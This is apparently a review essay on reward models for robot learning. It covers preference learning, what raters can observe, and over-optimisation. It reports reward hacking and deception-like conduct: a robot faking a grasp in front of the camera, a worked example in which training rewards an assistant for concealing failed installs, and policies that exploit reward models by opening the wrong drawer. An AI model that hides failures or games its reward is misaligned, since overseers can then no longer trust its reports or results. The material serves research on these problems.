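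One study built six small grid worlds with misleading features. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples while it moves and settles when it stops. In rollouts that go straight to the goal and stop there, still water accompanies success, so a reward model may learn to reward standing still anywhere. Choosing the most informative pair to compare, by either of two standard rules, often gave results statistically indistinguishable from those of ordinary preference learning. This may be because both rules select pairs about which the model is uncertain. If every version of the model that fits the data relies on still water, the model won't be uncertain about a pair that would expose the mistake.

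The team's method places one rollout at a time in a full ranking through a series of comparisons. A ranking of ten rollouts implies 45 preferences, many of which the rater never had to state. The method had the highest average return in five of the six worlds, but with five runs per method the statistical evidence was modest. A wrong answer could also misplace a rollout relative to many others, and the experiments did little to test this because the simulated rater made few errors.

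Any such rule can only choose from the rollouts it has, so it can't select a comparison involving a large blue box if nobody has recorded one. The method in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (Tung, Hayes and Roncone, 2025) therefore changes the scene as well. It samples several rewards that fit the answers so far, works out what the robot would do under each, and looks for an environment in which comparing those behaviours would be informative. *CRED* (2026), a later version, notes that existing methods generally stay within one fixed environment. The 2025 tests used grid worlds and navigation on street maps, where changing the scene takes little work, whereas in a kitchen somebody would have to find a blue box.

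A robot can also vary the form of its questions. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024), simulated robots chose between formats such as approval, corrections, rankings and demonstrations to learn penalties for side effects such as breaking a vase. The method asks more questions in the kinds of situation where earlier answers contradicted its predictions, and it accounts for the effort each format requires. Used alone, corrections reduced the harm with fewer queries than the other formats, while rankings worked better in combination with corrections. The answers were simulated and assumed to be accurate. In the vase task, the model that predicted harm received only two features, whether a vase was present and whether the floor was carpeted. Both are relevant to the harm, so the task didn't test whether the model would mistakenly rely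 on an irrelevant feature.

### Whether people know their own reasons

ReCouPLe assumes that a rater's explanation gives the real reason for their choice. Psychology experiments on choice blindness suggest that it may not. In these experiments, a researcher secretly swaps the option someone chose for the one they rejected, and some people then defend the rejected option as if they had chosen it.

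*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports the same effect among people who judge AI systems. Fifty online participants picked the better of two AI-written answers, and in 200 trials the researchers swapped the answers afterwards. Some participants justified the answer they had rejected by pointing to its features. Others didn't report a swap but gave reasons that fitted their original choice. A stated reason can therefore be informative even when the person is confused about which answer they picked.

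These participants read text, and raters who watch a robot drop a plate may be more certain of their reasons, but subtler judgements are more worrying. For example, a rater might prefer the slower rollout because it looks calm, but say that the plate landed more gently. ReCouPLe would then push the reward towards gentle landings and penalise any difference due to speed. Hwang and colleagues tested missing and reworded reasons, but not false ones.

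People might occasionally improve the reward by giving a false reason for their choice. Some may favour quick motions because such motions look competent to them, but not endorse that bias on reflection. If they say they chose a motion because it had fewer bumps, a model trained on that reason will reward fewer bumps. Whether this is an error depends on whether the reward is meant to predict people's choices or to reflect what they would endorse.

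### A test that would settle it

The experiments that deliberately changed the features accompanying the preferred behaviour used generated labels. RAPL's hardware experiments used a real person's rankings but didn't deliberately change those features. A decisive test would need to combine human rankings with deliberate changes to those features.

Raters would compare recordings of a real robot laying a table, in which the gentle rollouts are mostly the slow ones. Half the raters would also give reasons. Both groups would have the same total rating time, since writing a reason takes time that could go into more comparisons. The researchers would then record new pairs, each pairing a quick, gentle rollout with a slow, rough one, and ask people who hadn't seen the earlier recordings which they prefer. About 400 such pairs would be enough to measure a reward model's accuracy to within five percentage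 points.

Repeating the training with increasingly many comparisons would show whether supporters or critics of training on comparisons alone are right. If the model trained this way catches up on the altered pairs, the supporters have a good case, and the remaining question is how much the extra comparisons cost to collect. If it levels off while the model trained on reasons keeps improving, the critics have a good case.

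The researchers could also use the same recordings to check the reasons raters give. If a rater claims to have chosen the gentler landing, they could show that rater two rollouts that land equally gently and differ only in speed. If the rater still prefers the slower one, gentleness wasn't the whole reason. The researchers would also have to train a policy on each reward and let people judge the result. Tien and colleagues' reward models predicted more than nine in ten held-out comparisons, but an arm trained with them still spun in place.

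## Can raters see what makes a motion dangerous?

A reward model can penalise only the harm that raters noticed, even if it learns the true reason for every preference. A video of a robot handing someone a saucepan shows where the pan goes, but not how hot it is, how hard the fingers grip it or whether the handle has begun to slip, and the robot's arm may block the view of the person's hand. Some researchers think such gaps explain why reward models give bad motions high scores. Others, including Tian and colleagues, hold that people judge these videos well and that the problem lies in the models. The remedy depends on which view is right, because more sensors won't help much if raters can already see the harm, and collecting more failure videos will do little if the footage leaves it out.

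### A hand in front of the camera

An early example comes from Christiano and colleagues' work on simulated robots. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a first-hand account of the project, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to hold its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. In a flat image, this can look the same as a real grasp. Raters presumably preferred clips that looked like a grasp, and training rewarded the policy for producing more of them, which doesn't require the robot to have planned to deceive anyone.

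The team fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped raters judge depth. More comparisons from the old view would only have reinforced the mistake. The fix was simple because the team could tell that depth was missing and knew how to show it. Raters have no such visual cue for a bruise under a peach's skin or a grip that is about to fail.

### When hiding a failure pays

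Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what training does when raters see only part of what happened. A rater who sees an observation $o$ has to guess which course of events $s$ produced it. Write $G(s)$ for how good those events really are by the rater's own standards, and $B(s \mid o)$ for the probability that the rater gives them. The observation then looks as good as

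$$G_{\text{obs}}(o) = \sum_s B(s \mid o)\, G(s),$$

and the rater chooses between two rollouts according to the Bradley-Terry model, with these values in place of the true ones. If the same events always look the same, a reward model with unlimited comparisons learns $G_{\text{obs}}$, up to the usual constant. The policy with the highest reward is therefore the one whose rollouts look best.

In their worked example, an AI assistant installs software and raters read only the log. The assistant has installed one program, worth 1 point, and may try to install a second. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The assistant can also suppress error messages, and concealing a failure subtracts a further $r$ points. In the table, $r = 5$, and a rater who sees no message about the second program thinks there is a 30% chance that the assistant concealed a failure.

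| What happened | What the log shows about the second program | True value | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second program installed | Success | 11 | 11 |
| No attempt | Nothing | 1 | −2 |
| Failure, error shown | Error | −4 | −4 |
| Failure, error hidden | Nothing | −9 | −2 |

This rater values an empty entry at $0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-9) = -2$, two points more than a visible failure. Suppose the installation works 80% of the time. An assistant that shows its errors averages $0.8 \times 11 + 0.2 \times (-4) = 8.0$. One that hides them averages 7.0 but appears to the rater to average 8.4, so training favours hiding errors.

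For a rater with suspicion $p$, the empty entry is worth $1 - p(5 + r)$. Hiding a failure is advantageous whenever this exceeds −4, or equivalently when $p < 5/(5+r)$. The threshold in the example is 50%. A robot's equivalent of a suppressed error message might be a spill hidden behind its arm, where raters assume nothing happened.

Raters can't solve the problem just by becoming more suspicious. The rater in the table already undervalues the assistant's honest decision not to try, at −2 instead of 1. A policy may then do worse work to look trustworthy, like a robot that wastes time holding every plate up to the camera to show it isn't cracked. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification. When a policy instead looks better because it makes raters overestimate it, they call this deceptive inflation. They prove that if the best-looking policy isn't truly the best, and the truly best one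 looks worse, the best-looking policy must show at least one of these faults compared with the truly best one.

A reward model could in principle correct for what raters couldn't see. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small tests with simulated raters, giving the training procedure the raters' exact beliefs. The procedure found the best policy in three tests where ordinary training had failed, though the researchers attributed one of these successes to luck. In the fourth, two outcomes produced identical logs, so no number of comparisons could have revealed their separate values. With real people, someone would also have to find out how suspicious each rater is. The theory doesn't predict how often robots will mislead raters in practice. It also assumes that raters never learn, whereas a person who finds a puddle behind the counter will presumably trust the next video less.

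### Whether the harm was in plain view

Tian and colleagues accept that limited observability is a problem, and they list force, touch, sound and temperature among the signals that reward models lack. But they argue that the missing signals can't fully explain the over-rewarding they found, because people judged the same behaviour accurately without them.

This reply works well for the lid that hit the bowl and the nuts that spilled, since anyone can see both in the videos. Penalty labels also made GVL more accurate without any new sensor, so the video contained information the model hadn't been using, unless the gain came from overlap between the examples and the test tasks.

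The human evaluators may not have relied on video alone. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes evaluators who set up the scene and ran the robot themselves. They were presumably beside it, where they could hear a plate bang, look round the arm and pick up an object to check it. Their scores may therefore reflect information missing from the recordings that the reward models received.

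RoboArena's scores also measure only the furthest progress that a policy made on the task, with 100 for completing it. Evaluators regularly gave two rollouts the same score but clearly preferred one, for instance because the robot moved faster or more confidently. Tian and colleagues' test leaves out these ties, so it ignores those preferences. The test may also contain few of the most dangerous motions, because a specially trained RoboArena evaluator tries each new policy first, ready to step in before it damages the robot.

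Tian and colleagues treat human scores as the ground truth, so their results can't reveal harm that the raters also missed. Suppose one rollout in each of 100 pairs bruises a peach. Raters notice the bruise in 60 pairs and prefer the other rollout. In the remaining 40, they miss the bruise and prefer the rollout that caused it because it was faster. A reward model that detected every bruise would agree with the raters on 60 pairs, an accuracy of 0.6, while a model that missed the same bruises as the raters would score 1.0. A low score could therefore mean that the model detects less harm than the raters or more.

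The models are less accurate on tool use than on pick-and-place, but that doesn't answer the question either. Wiping a whiteboard requires the right pressure, which is hard to see in video, but it also involves visible errors that a better-trained model might catch.

### How much force a video can show

In *Feel the Force*, Adeniji, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that visual demonstrations alone don't contain enough information to infer precise contact forces. They had people demonstrate tasks while wearing a glove that measures touch, and trained a robot to reproduce the forces. The robot succeeded in 77% of attempts across five force-sensitive tasks.

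Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robot Learning with Visual Predicted Force*, estimate force from images. Their gripper has flexible fingers that bend under load, and a network trained on calibration data estimates the force from the bending. The robot proposes several actions, predicts the force each would produce, and carries out the one closest to a target from the demonstrations. The finished system needs no force or touch sensor. The team tested it on tasks such as picking berries and grasping empty cans.

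These results are compatible. A network can estimate force from a bending finger because it has learned how far the finger bends under a given load, but a rater has no such training, and a stiff metal finger would hardly bend at all. Both projects trained policies, so neither tested whether raters or reward models judge motions better with force information. The knife-peeling study's comparison was too small to show whether force sensing helps a policy. Researchers could display visual force estimates beside the video to help raters, much as the white lines gave raters a sense of depth.

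### Feeling safe and being safe

Raters who say a motion looks safe are reporting perceived safety. Measured safety concerns physical quantities such as distance, speed and force, and the injuries they could cause. Perceived safety can be lower or higher than measured safety. A fast arm that reliably stops in time may frighten people, while a gripper that closes slowly on a finger may look harmless.

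*Integrating Perceptions* (Pandey, Parasuraman and Doshi, 2025) recorded safety ratings alongside distance and speed, but not force. The robot was a wheeled platform, not an arm, in a simulated medical evacuation. It carried 31 of the 61 participants as casualties, while the other 30 stood by its route as bystanders. Each participant experienced two trips at 0.3 metres per second, two at 0.75, and two remote-controlled trips at 0.5. On a scale from 1 (unsafe) to 7 (overly safe), bystanders' ratings averaged 5.46 and casualties' averaged 4.23.

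Bystanders and casualties saw the same robot at the same speeds, but the robot came much closer to the casualties, so part of the difference may reflect their greater exposure. The result is still a concern for reward models, because someone rating a video is even further removed from the robot than a bystander. If casualties have reasons for unease that an onlooker doesn't share, the robot won't learn about those reasons from the onlooker's preferences.

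Pandey and colleagues also fitted a safety index to each person. For an approaching robot at distance $d$, with stopping distance $d_{\text{stop}}$, the index is roughly

$$\left(\frac{d - d_{\text{stop}} - 0.46}{3.7 - 0.46}\right)^{\rho},$$

limited to values between 0 and 1. The distances are in metres and mark the edges of what researchers call intimate and public space. The exponent $\rho$ captures how a person feels about closeness, and a lower value means more tolerance. If the robot is 1.5 metres away after subtracting its stopping distance, the fraction is 0.32. The average $\rho$ among bystanders was 0.97, which gives an index of 0.33. The casualties' average of 0.29 gives 0.72.

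The researchers take the low $\rho$ to mean that casualties were comfortable with closeness and felt safer, yet the casualties' own ratings were lower. A simpler explanation is that the robot had to come right up to them, so only a low exponent could turn such short distances into middling ratings. The researchers also conclude that casualties felt less safe on the second trip in each mode than on the first, because the casualties' index fell from 0.88 to 0.83. But the casualties' ratings of how safe they felt rose from 3.58 to 4.11 out of 5. The ratings seem the better evidence of how people felt, since the index combines them with the robot's movements.

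Even after this fitting, distance and speed left much of people's judgement unexplained. The index had a correlation of 0.45 with bystanders' overall safety ratings and 0.51 with casualties', so it explained about a fifth and a quarter of the variation, respectively. Bystanders who agreed more strongly that the robot had completed its tasks also tended to have a higher index. If people infer safety partly from competence, their safety ratings will partly duplicate the success label.

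*The Perceived Danger (PD) Scale (2025)* describes an experiment that tested a robot at two speeds while keeping people out of its reach. Twenty-one participants stood 4 metres from the starting point of Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, and watched it take a screwdriver from a board, walk towards them and drop the screwdriver about a metre away. The researchers limited Spot's travel to 3 metres. A difference in ratings between the two speeds would therefore show a change in perception without a change in the risk of collision.

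Experiments like this can show when a harmless motion alarms people. Researchers can't ethically run the reverse experiment, in which a motion looks harmless but injures the volunteer. The evidence on perceived safety therefore provides little information about high scores for dangerous motions, which are the more important error for a reward model.

### Reward models that use touch

If video hides contact, a reward model could take touch as an input. Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TaRL*, trained one on touch alone and believe it is the first to learn rewards from tactile demonstrations. A sensor on each of the gripper's two fingers records how its surface deforms. The network uses 16 moments from the rollout so far to predict how far the task has progressed. Its training resembles ReWiND's but adds real failures, which get a target of zero. People judge only whether each attempt succeeded.

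Touch carries information that helps a robot succeed. On a small real arm, the reward model learned from 40 successful and 40 failed attempts at each task. The team then trained policies on 180 stored attempts with the object in other positions. Adding the touch reward to a success label raised the success rate for picking up a cube from 37% to 97%, averaged over three training runs. The rate rose by 45 percentage points for picking up a peg and by 10 for inserting it. In one simulated gear assembly, ReWiND's video-based reward levelled off once the gripper reached the object, while the touch reward kept rising until the task was complete.

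TaRL can't learn how much force is too much, however, because it divides all the readings in a sequence by the largest one, which discards their absolute size. Readings of 1, 2 and 4 become 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and so do readings of 2, 4 and 8. A robot that squeezes twice as hard in the same pattern therefore gets the same reward. Wu and colleagues chose this scaling so that the reward would carry over to new objects, and it helped when they moved from placing a box to placing a can. They don't report whether objects were damaged or whether the reward agreed with human raters, so the experiments show only that touch improved task success.

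Another design keeps force out of the learned preference. *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions (2025)* adds a force penalty, with a weight of 0.1, to a reward learned from comparisons. The penalty grows with the square of the contact force, so doubling the force quadruples the penalty. It applies whether or not anyone can see the force. But the comparisons came from a vision-language model or a time-based rule, so they can't show whether the combined reward matches human judgement. A fixed weight also lets the robot trade force against other rewards, as in the plate handover example.

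A person receiving care could state a preference about force that an onlooker couldn't. *Assistax* (Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues, 2025) simulates such preferences in care tasks such as scratching an itch, which calls for 3 newtons of force, and brushing teeth, which calls for 1. Each simulated patient has a preferred range of force and speed and may dislike repeated new contacts. These preferences account for 40% to 50% of the maximum reward at each step. The benchmark can test whether robots adapt to stated preferences about force, but it can't show what real patients would prefer, because a program generated all the preferences. None of these three systems uses sound, although a microphone could pick up a plate landing hard.

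Adding a sensor to the reward model won't fix labels from raters who lacked that sensor's information. If raters approve a rollout because they couldn't see that the robot crushed a peach, the model learns to associate high force readings with approval. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight (2025)* proposes that if the model understands nothing in the recordings better than the raters do, it should be trained only on what they saw. This gives the model and the raters the same information, but the labels still miss the hidden harm. To capture it, raters need to see the force readings too, or the labels have to come from measured damage.

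### Checking raters against measured damage

An experiment using fruit and glassware in place of people would settle much of this dispute. A robot would move ripe peaches, thin glasses and full cups, and reach past a dummy hand fitted with pressure sensors. The researchers would record several camera views, sound and gripper force, then measure the damage, including bruises that take a day to appear. They would then pair rollouts of the same task, including many pairs in which the smoother-looking rollout did more harm.

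Three randomly chosen groups of raters would judge which rollout in each pair did less damage. One group would see a single camera view, another would get all the views with sound, and the third would also see a moving graph of the force. If the single-camera group did nearly as well as the others, and all did well, Tian and colleagues would be right that people can judge from video and that the models should be able to as well. If the single-camera group's accuracy fell to chance on the pairs with hidden damage while the group with the force graph did well, more failure videos with ordinary human labels would mostly teach reward models to miss the same damage.

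The researchers could then train reward models on the labels from the first and last groups, with and without force readings as an input, and test them against the measured damage instead of raters' judgements. The most informative model would take only video as input but learn from raters who saw the force graph. If it predicted damage well on new objects, the video must have contained evidence that people had been unable to recognise.

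Each rater should also say which motion they would rather stand beside. That answer measures perceived safety. A developer might reasonably want a robot to avoid motions that feel unsafe to people, even when the force readings show that those motions are harmless.

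## Does the reward hold up when a robot is trained on it?

A reward model can agree with raters on recorded rollouts and still be a bad objective for training, because a policy in training, unlike a recording, changes to produce more of whatever scores well. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026), which introduces the reward model of that name, argues that accuracy on held-out recordings is a good guide to how well a trained policy will perform. *CriticHack* reports a counterexample, in which reward models that separated successes from failures quite well still taught a robot to open the wrong drawer.

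If a robot is trained too hard on a learned reward, the reward can rise while the robot gets worse at what people wanted. This is called over-optimisation, and it can happen because the learned reward only approximates what people want. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats over-optimisation as a problem of making decisions with a misspecified model.

### How selection finds the errors

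Suppose a robot considers 16 motions for picking up a plate, all equally good. The reward model scores each motion at its true value plus an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The robot carries out the motion with the highest score, which is the one with the largest error. On average, the reward model overrates the chosen motion by about 1.8 with 16 candidates and about 2.5 with 100.

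This does no damage when the motions are equally good, though it misleads anyone who reads the score. If the motions also differ in true quality, with a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring of 16 scores about 2.5 above average, and half of that reflects better quality. Selection therefore helps as long as the errors are unrelated to quality. It does harm when the reward model gives its highest scores to bad motions.

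False positives also cause trouble when a policy seldom succeeds, because even a low false positive rate can make many of the accepted rollouts failures. If a policy succeeds in 10% of 1,000 attempts, a judge that accepts 90% of successes and 5% of failures will accept 90 of the 100 successes and 45 of the 900 failures, so a third of the accepted rollouts will be failures. Real detectors can be less accurate. In *So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?* (2024), a script that checked whether a robot had folded a sock had false positive and false negative rates of around 20%, and a classifier trained on about 900 recordings was still wrong about 15% of the time. With the same policy, if a judge wrongly rejected 15% of successes and wrongly accepted 15% of failures, 61% of the accepted rollouts would be failures.

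If the judge's mistakes are random, failures make up a smaller share of the accepted rollouts as the policy improves. At a success rate of 50%, the judge in the first example accepts 450 successes and 25 failures, so only 5% of the accepted rollouts are failures. But suppose the original 45 false positives all came from picking up the wrong object, and the judge accepts every such rollout. A policy that perfectly imitates the accepted rollouts then succeeds 67% of the time and picks up the wrong object 33% of the time. In the next round, the judge accepts 90% of the successes and all the wrong-object rollouts, which raises the wrong-object share to 36%. Success has still risen from 10% to 64% over the two rounds, so the developer has little reason to suspect a problem.

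Well before the current reward models, robot researchers knew that a policy could exploit the model judging it. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) warns that a policy can learn to reach states unlike any in a success classifier's training data, which the classifier then wrongly classifies as successes. For language models, the standard reference is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023). *CriticHack* cites it for the classic symptom of this exploitation, a decline in a separate measure of true quality as training on the learned reward continues.

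### Evidence that accuracy carries over

Lee and colleagues trained a reward model to grade simulated rollouts from 1 to 5, saved copies of it at different stages of training, and used the copies to train policies on three tasks. A copy's accuracy on held-out rollouts correlated at 0.83 with the success of the policies trained on it. This is good evidence that a bad reward model makes a bad policy. It is less useful for choosing between two good reward models, because the copies ranged from one with no reward training to one that was fully trained.

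They also compared learned rewards with rewards given by a person on a real robot arm. In one condition, a person gave a reward of 1 for each success. In the others, a reward model graded each attempt. Each success rate comes from 20 trials.

| Source of the reward | Toy monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward (8 billion parameters) | 50% | 80% |
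| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

RoboReward was also more accurate than the other model on the team's human-checked recordings, with an average error of 0.67 grades compared with 0.91. Lee and colleagues point out that this ranking matches the one from robot training, but with only two models, the rankings would match half the time by chance.

*Grana* (2026) reports a similar pattern with four reward sources that each scored the same 45 to 50 stored rollouts per task. Sources with lower errors on other tasks produced policies with higher or equal success. The best source led by three successes on each task, out of 20 trials on one and 12 on the other.

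Reward models that predict preferences better don't always produce better policies. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compared reward models that differed markedly in how well they predicted preferences, but all led to similar policies on 12 simulated control tasks. Perhaps even the worst model was good enough. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) also cautions that a successful policy doesn't prove its reward was accurate.

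### A robot that opens the wrong drawer

In the main *CriticHack* experiment, a simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The team trained one policy on Robometer's score, another on RoboReward's, and a third on the simulator's record of how far the middle drawer had opened. They repeated each training run several times, then ran some of the policies on a real Franka arm. A wrong-drawer failure means the robot opened the upper drawer further and did not complete the task.

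| Training | Simulated: success | Simulated: wrong drawer | Real: success | Real: wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17% | 14% | 11% | 8% |
| Robometer | 27% | 25% | 18% | 24% |
| RoboReward | 23% | 26% | – | – |
| Simulator's record | 31% | 16% | 20% | 10% |

Training on Robometer made the real robot succeed more often, but also nearly tripled how often it opened the wrong drawer. Each row covers 120 real trials. The 14-point gap between Robometer and the simulator's record has a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 points, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain.

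The usual test of a reward model would not have caught this. Before training, a randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. But it outscored a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time, which is close to guessing. The wrong-drawer rollouts made up just 17% of the failures, and Robometer did well on the rest, where the robot mostly achieved very little:

$$0.17 \times 0.54 + 0.83 \times 0.91 \approx 0.85.$$

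The team explains the result with a formula for training that includes a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the probabilities of different rollouts have changed. If $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $r$ the learned reward and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty, the best policy gives rollout $\tau$ the probability

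$$\pi(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}.$$

Gentle training makes a kind of rollout more common if its average reward is above the average for all rollouts. On the drawer task, successes averaged 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61. The average for all rollouts was 0.32, which implies about 0.18 for the other failures. If every rollout received the average reward of its kind, training with $\beta = 0.5$ would raise successes from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%, which is close to what happened. With $\beta = 0.1$, they would rise to 61% and 37%, and the other failures would nearly vanish.

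Both numbers rise even though the reward model scores successes slightly higher. If the wrong drawer scores higher than the right one, strong enough training eventually replaces successes with wrong-drawer failures. The team saw this in a simpler version of the experiment, where training could only choose among 24 fixed noise inputs to an unchanged policy. The stronger of two training methods made success fall in both runs that used Robometer on the drawer task.

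A developer can also use the formula before training by running the starting policy a few hundred times, sorting the rollouts into successes, wrong-object failures and other failures, and comparing their average rewards. The team applied this check in nine studies and correctly predicted in all of them whether wrong-object failures would grow, making seven of the predictions before training. In one arrangement of a block-stacking task, wrong-object stacks earned an average reward of 0.67 and correct ones 0.55, and training on Robometer raised the rate of wrong-object stacks from 20% to 69%. The check only works for failures that someone has thought of in advance, as the team had with wrong objects.

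### Scores that rise without success

A flawed reward can mislead a policy more when the policy starts from scratch, because it tries many motions that nobody would record. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained robots on 40 tasks, nearly all simulated. The robots started with random movements, and their only reward was a model's estimate of their progress. Comparing each model's highest estimate with the true progress showed that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly failed by giving high estimates to robots that hadn't done the task. Policies trained on GPT-5's estimates reached 50% success on only seven tasks, and those trained on Gemini's on five. Policies trained on estimates from the team's own model, SOLE-R1, reached it on 24. When SOLE-R1 failed, it more often gave estimates that were too flat or noisy to learn from.

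GPT-5 had ranked third of 22 models on Lee and colleagues' recordings, ahead of Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 and the smaller version of RoboReward. RoboReward also did badly when policies were trained from scratch, with almost no success outside one set of simulated tasks, although Lee and colleagues had used it to improve a trained policy on a real arm. The tasks differ, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that accuracy on recordings better predicts how useful a reward model will be for training when the starting policy already behaves much like the recorded robots. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are no longer the strongest general models, and newer ones may be harder to exploit.

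The most extreme gap between score and success comes from Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Dream2Reward*. They trained a simulated robot from scratch to close a microwave, using Robo-Dopamine as the reward, and tested the policy regularly. In the 20% of tests with the highest learned reward, the true success rate averaged 0.5%. In this case, though, a test on recordings would have shown that the reward was unreliable. On 400 recordings of real robots, Robo-Dopamine scored a success above a failure only 41% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

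In these comparisons, true success nearly always means that a simulator recorded the task as complete, not that people watched the trained robot and approved of how it moved. The experiments therefore show that learned rewards can diverge from task success, but they provide hardly any evidence on whether robots trained on those rewards move gently or safely.

### How hard each method pushes

Reward-weighted imitation is the training method least likely to exploit errors in the reward, because the policy learns only from stored rollouts. It can copy rollouts that were wrongly given a high reward, but it can't search for new ones. This may be why even the rough reward that Wu and colleagues learned from timing alone improved imitation.

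False positives still matter for imitation because a failure marked as a success enters the training data as an example to copy, as *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) points out. Liang and colleagues used reward models, including Robometer, and other methods to pick training clips from a mixed collection. Some of the alternatives found plenty of clips of the right task, but more of these showed failed or clumsy attempts than Robometer's did. Policies trained on Robometer's selection succeeded about 4.5 times as often as those trained on the best alternative's.

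Choosing among a policy's samples limits how often a flawed reward model can select a harmful motion. If that motion makes up one in 1,000 of the policy's proposals, a robot choosing once among 16 will select it at most 1.6% of the time, even if the reward model always scores it highest. The limit is higher over a whole rollout because the robot chooses many times. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for language models, found that a reward model's accuracy on recorded answers strongly predicted how well it would choose among samples. After reinforcement learning, the result also depended on whether the reward model and the policy came from the same model family.

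Online reinforcement learning has no such limit. Each update changes what the policy tries next, so a motion that it first made once in 1,000 tries can become the usual one, and the policy can learn motions that the starting policy would never have produced. Online training can still work. Wu and colleagues also used their model's scores for online training in simulation, and the success rate rose above that of the imitation policy. None of these teams applied all three methods to the same reward model with the same task and starting policy, so the ranking by pressure is based mostly on how the methods work.

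### Fresh labels, ensembles and a short leash

The most direct remedy is to keep asking people to judge new rollouts. If the robot starts opening the wrong drawer, raters report it, and the reward model learns from a mistake that the old recordings didn't contain. The 2019 work on success classifiers did this with a modest number of questions to the user during training, so the developers didn't have to collect every possible failure beforehand.

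New labels help only if the reward model can learn the intended goal from them. Tien and colleagues' policies still performed poorly after 50 rounds of new comparisons. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a similar failure in a small grid world where an agent should visit all the tomato plants. True performance fell after some rounds of new preferences and recovered after others. Even with 1,800 preferences, the reward model had learned to reward more time among tomatoes, so the agent stayed at a single plant.

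An ensemble is a group of separately trained reward models whose disagreement is a sign that their scores may be wrong. Developers can average the scores, or subtract a penalty where the models disagree. If four models make independent errors of equal size, averaging halves the error, and the highest-scoring of 16 equally good motions is overrated by 0.9 instead of 1.8. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, that motion is overrated by 1.4. If the models all make the same errors, averaging doesn't reduce the error.

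Many reward models learn from the same collections of demonstrations, so they probably share errors. Robometer and RoboReward both scored wrong-drawer failures well above their averages: Robometer gave them 0.61 against an average of 0.32, and RoboReward gave them 0.95 against 0.79. An ensemble of the two would presumably have given these failures a high reward with high confidence.

Tian and colleagues accept that uncertainty estimates have improved reward models for language. They object that successes alone can't calibrate the false positive rate, and that objection applies here too. Even if the reward model accepted none of 60 recorded failures, that would show only that its false positive rate is probably below 5%. That figure would cover only failures like those 60, and training produces new kinds.

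Schroeder and colleagues' results partly support the objection. When they trained SOLE-R1 only on expert videos and reversed clips, policies exploited it much more often. However, the bad examples they had removed were simulated demonstrations with random movements added, so the result supports training on bad behaviour, but not specifically collecting real failures.

Dream2Reward is the best evidence on the other side, because it learns from successes alone. A network predicts how the camera image should change over the next half second if the task is going well. The reward then compares the predicted change with the real one. With $a$ for how well their directions agree (from −1 to 1) and $m$ for how well their sizes agree (from 0 to 1), it is

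$$r = a\,m - 0.3\,(1 - m).$$

A change in the right direction but half the expected size has $a = 1$ and $m = 0.5$, and earns a reward of 0.35. A change of the expected size in the opposite direction earns −1. A robot that stalls near the goal stops earning reward because it is no longer making changes, whereas a progress score can stay high. Policies trained on this reward almost always succeeded at closing the microwave and a drawer.

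Zhang and colleagues also report that a success scored higher than a failure 95% of the time on their 400 recordings. This is less impressive than it looks, because 200 of the 234 successes were human demonstrations and every failure came from a policy. A model that only detected whether a person was controlling the robot would reach 93%. The team still needed the 166 failures to measure how well the reward worked. This supports Tian and colleagues' point about measuring false positives, but a reward model may be able to avoid some of them without being trained on any failures.

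Keeping the policy close to its starting point limits the damage but doesn't correct the reward. In the drawer example, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.5 cut wrong-drawer failures from 37% to 23%, but it also cut successes from 61% to 30%. *CriticHack* found that wrong-drawer failures grew with distance from the starting policy at every stage checked. Policies trained on rewards without this fault moved about as far, so distance alone can't be used to identify which policy is going wrong.

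The team's own remedy is to change the images that Robometer scores. After each simulated rollout, the software puts every object that the instruction doesn't name back where it started and redraws the images, so opening the upper drawer earns nothing. Wrong-drawer failures stayed at about the level reached with the simulator's record, both in simulation (16%) and on the real arm (11%), and success was just as high. The remedy has a drawback for safety, though, because if the robot knocks over a glass on its way to the drawer, the software stands the glass up again before Robometer scores the images.

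### Tracking the reward and the raters together

An experiment that would settle the dispute has to track both the learned reward and human judgement over the same training. *SeekJudge* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate computers, provides a suitable measure. It compares how much the share of passing rollouts rises according to the reward model and according to a rule-based check. If the reward model's pass rate goes from 20% to 80% while the check's goes from 20% to 50%, 30 percentage points of the apparent improvement are unconfirmed.

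For robots, raters would replace the rule-based check. Researchers would take several reward models whose accuracy on recordings is known and use each one for weighted imitation, for choosing among samples and for online reinforcement learning, starting from the same policy each time. At regular intervals, they would draw 200 rollouts at random, including low-scoring ones, which is enough to estimate the raters' pass rate to within about seven points. The raters wouldn't know which reward or stage of training a rollout came from. They would also say what went wrong in each failure and whether the way the robot moved in each success was acceptable.

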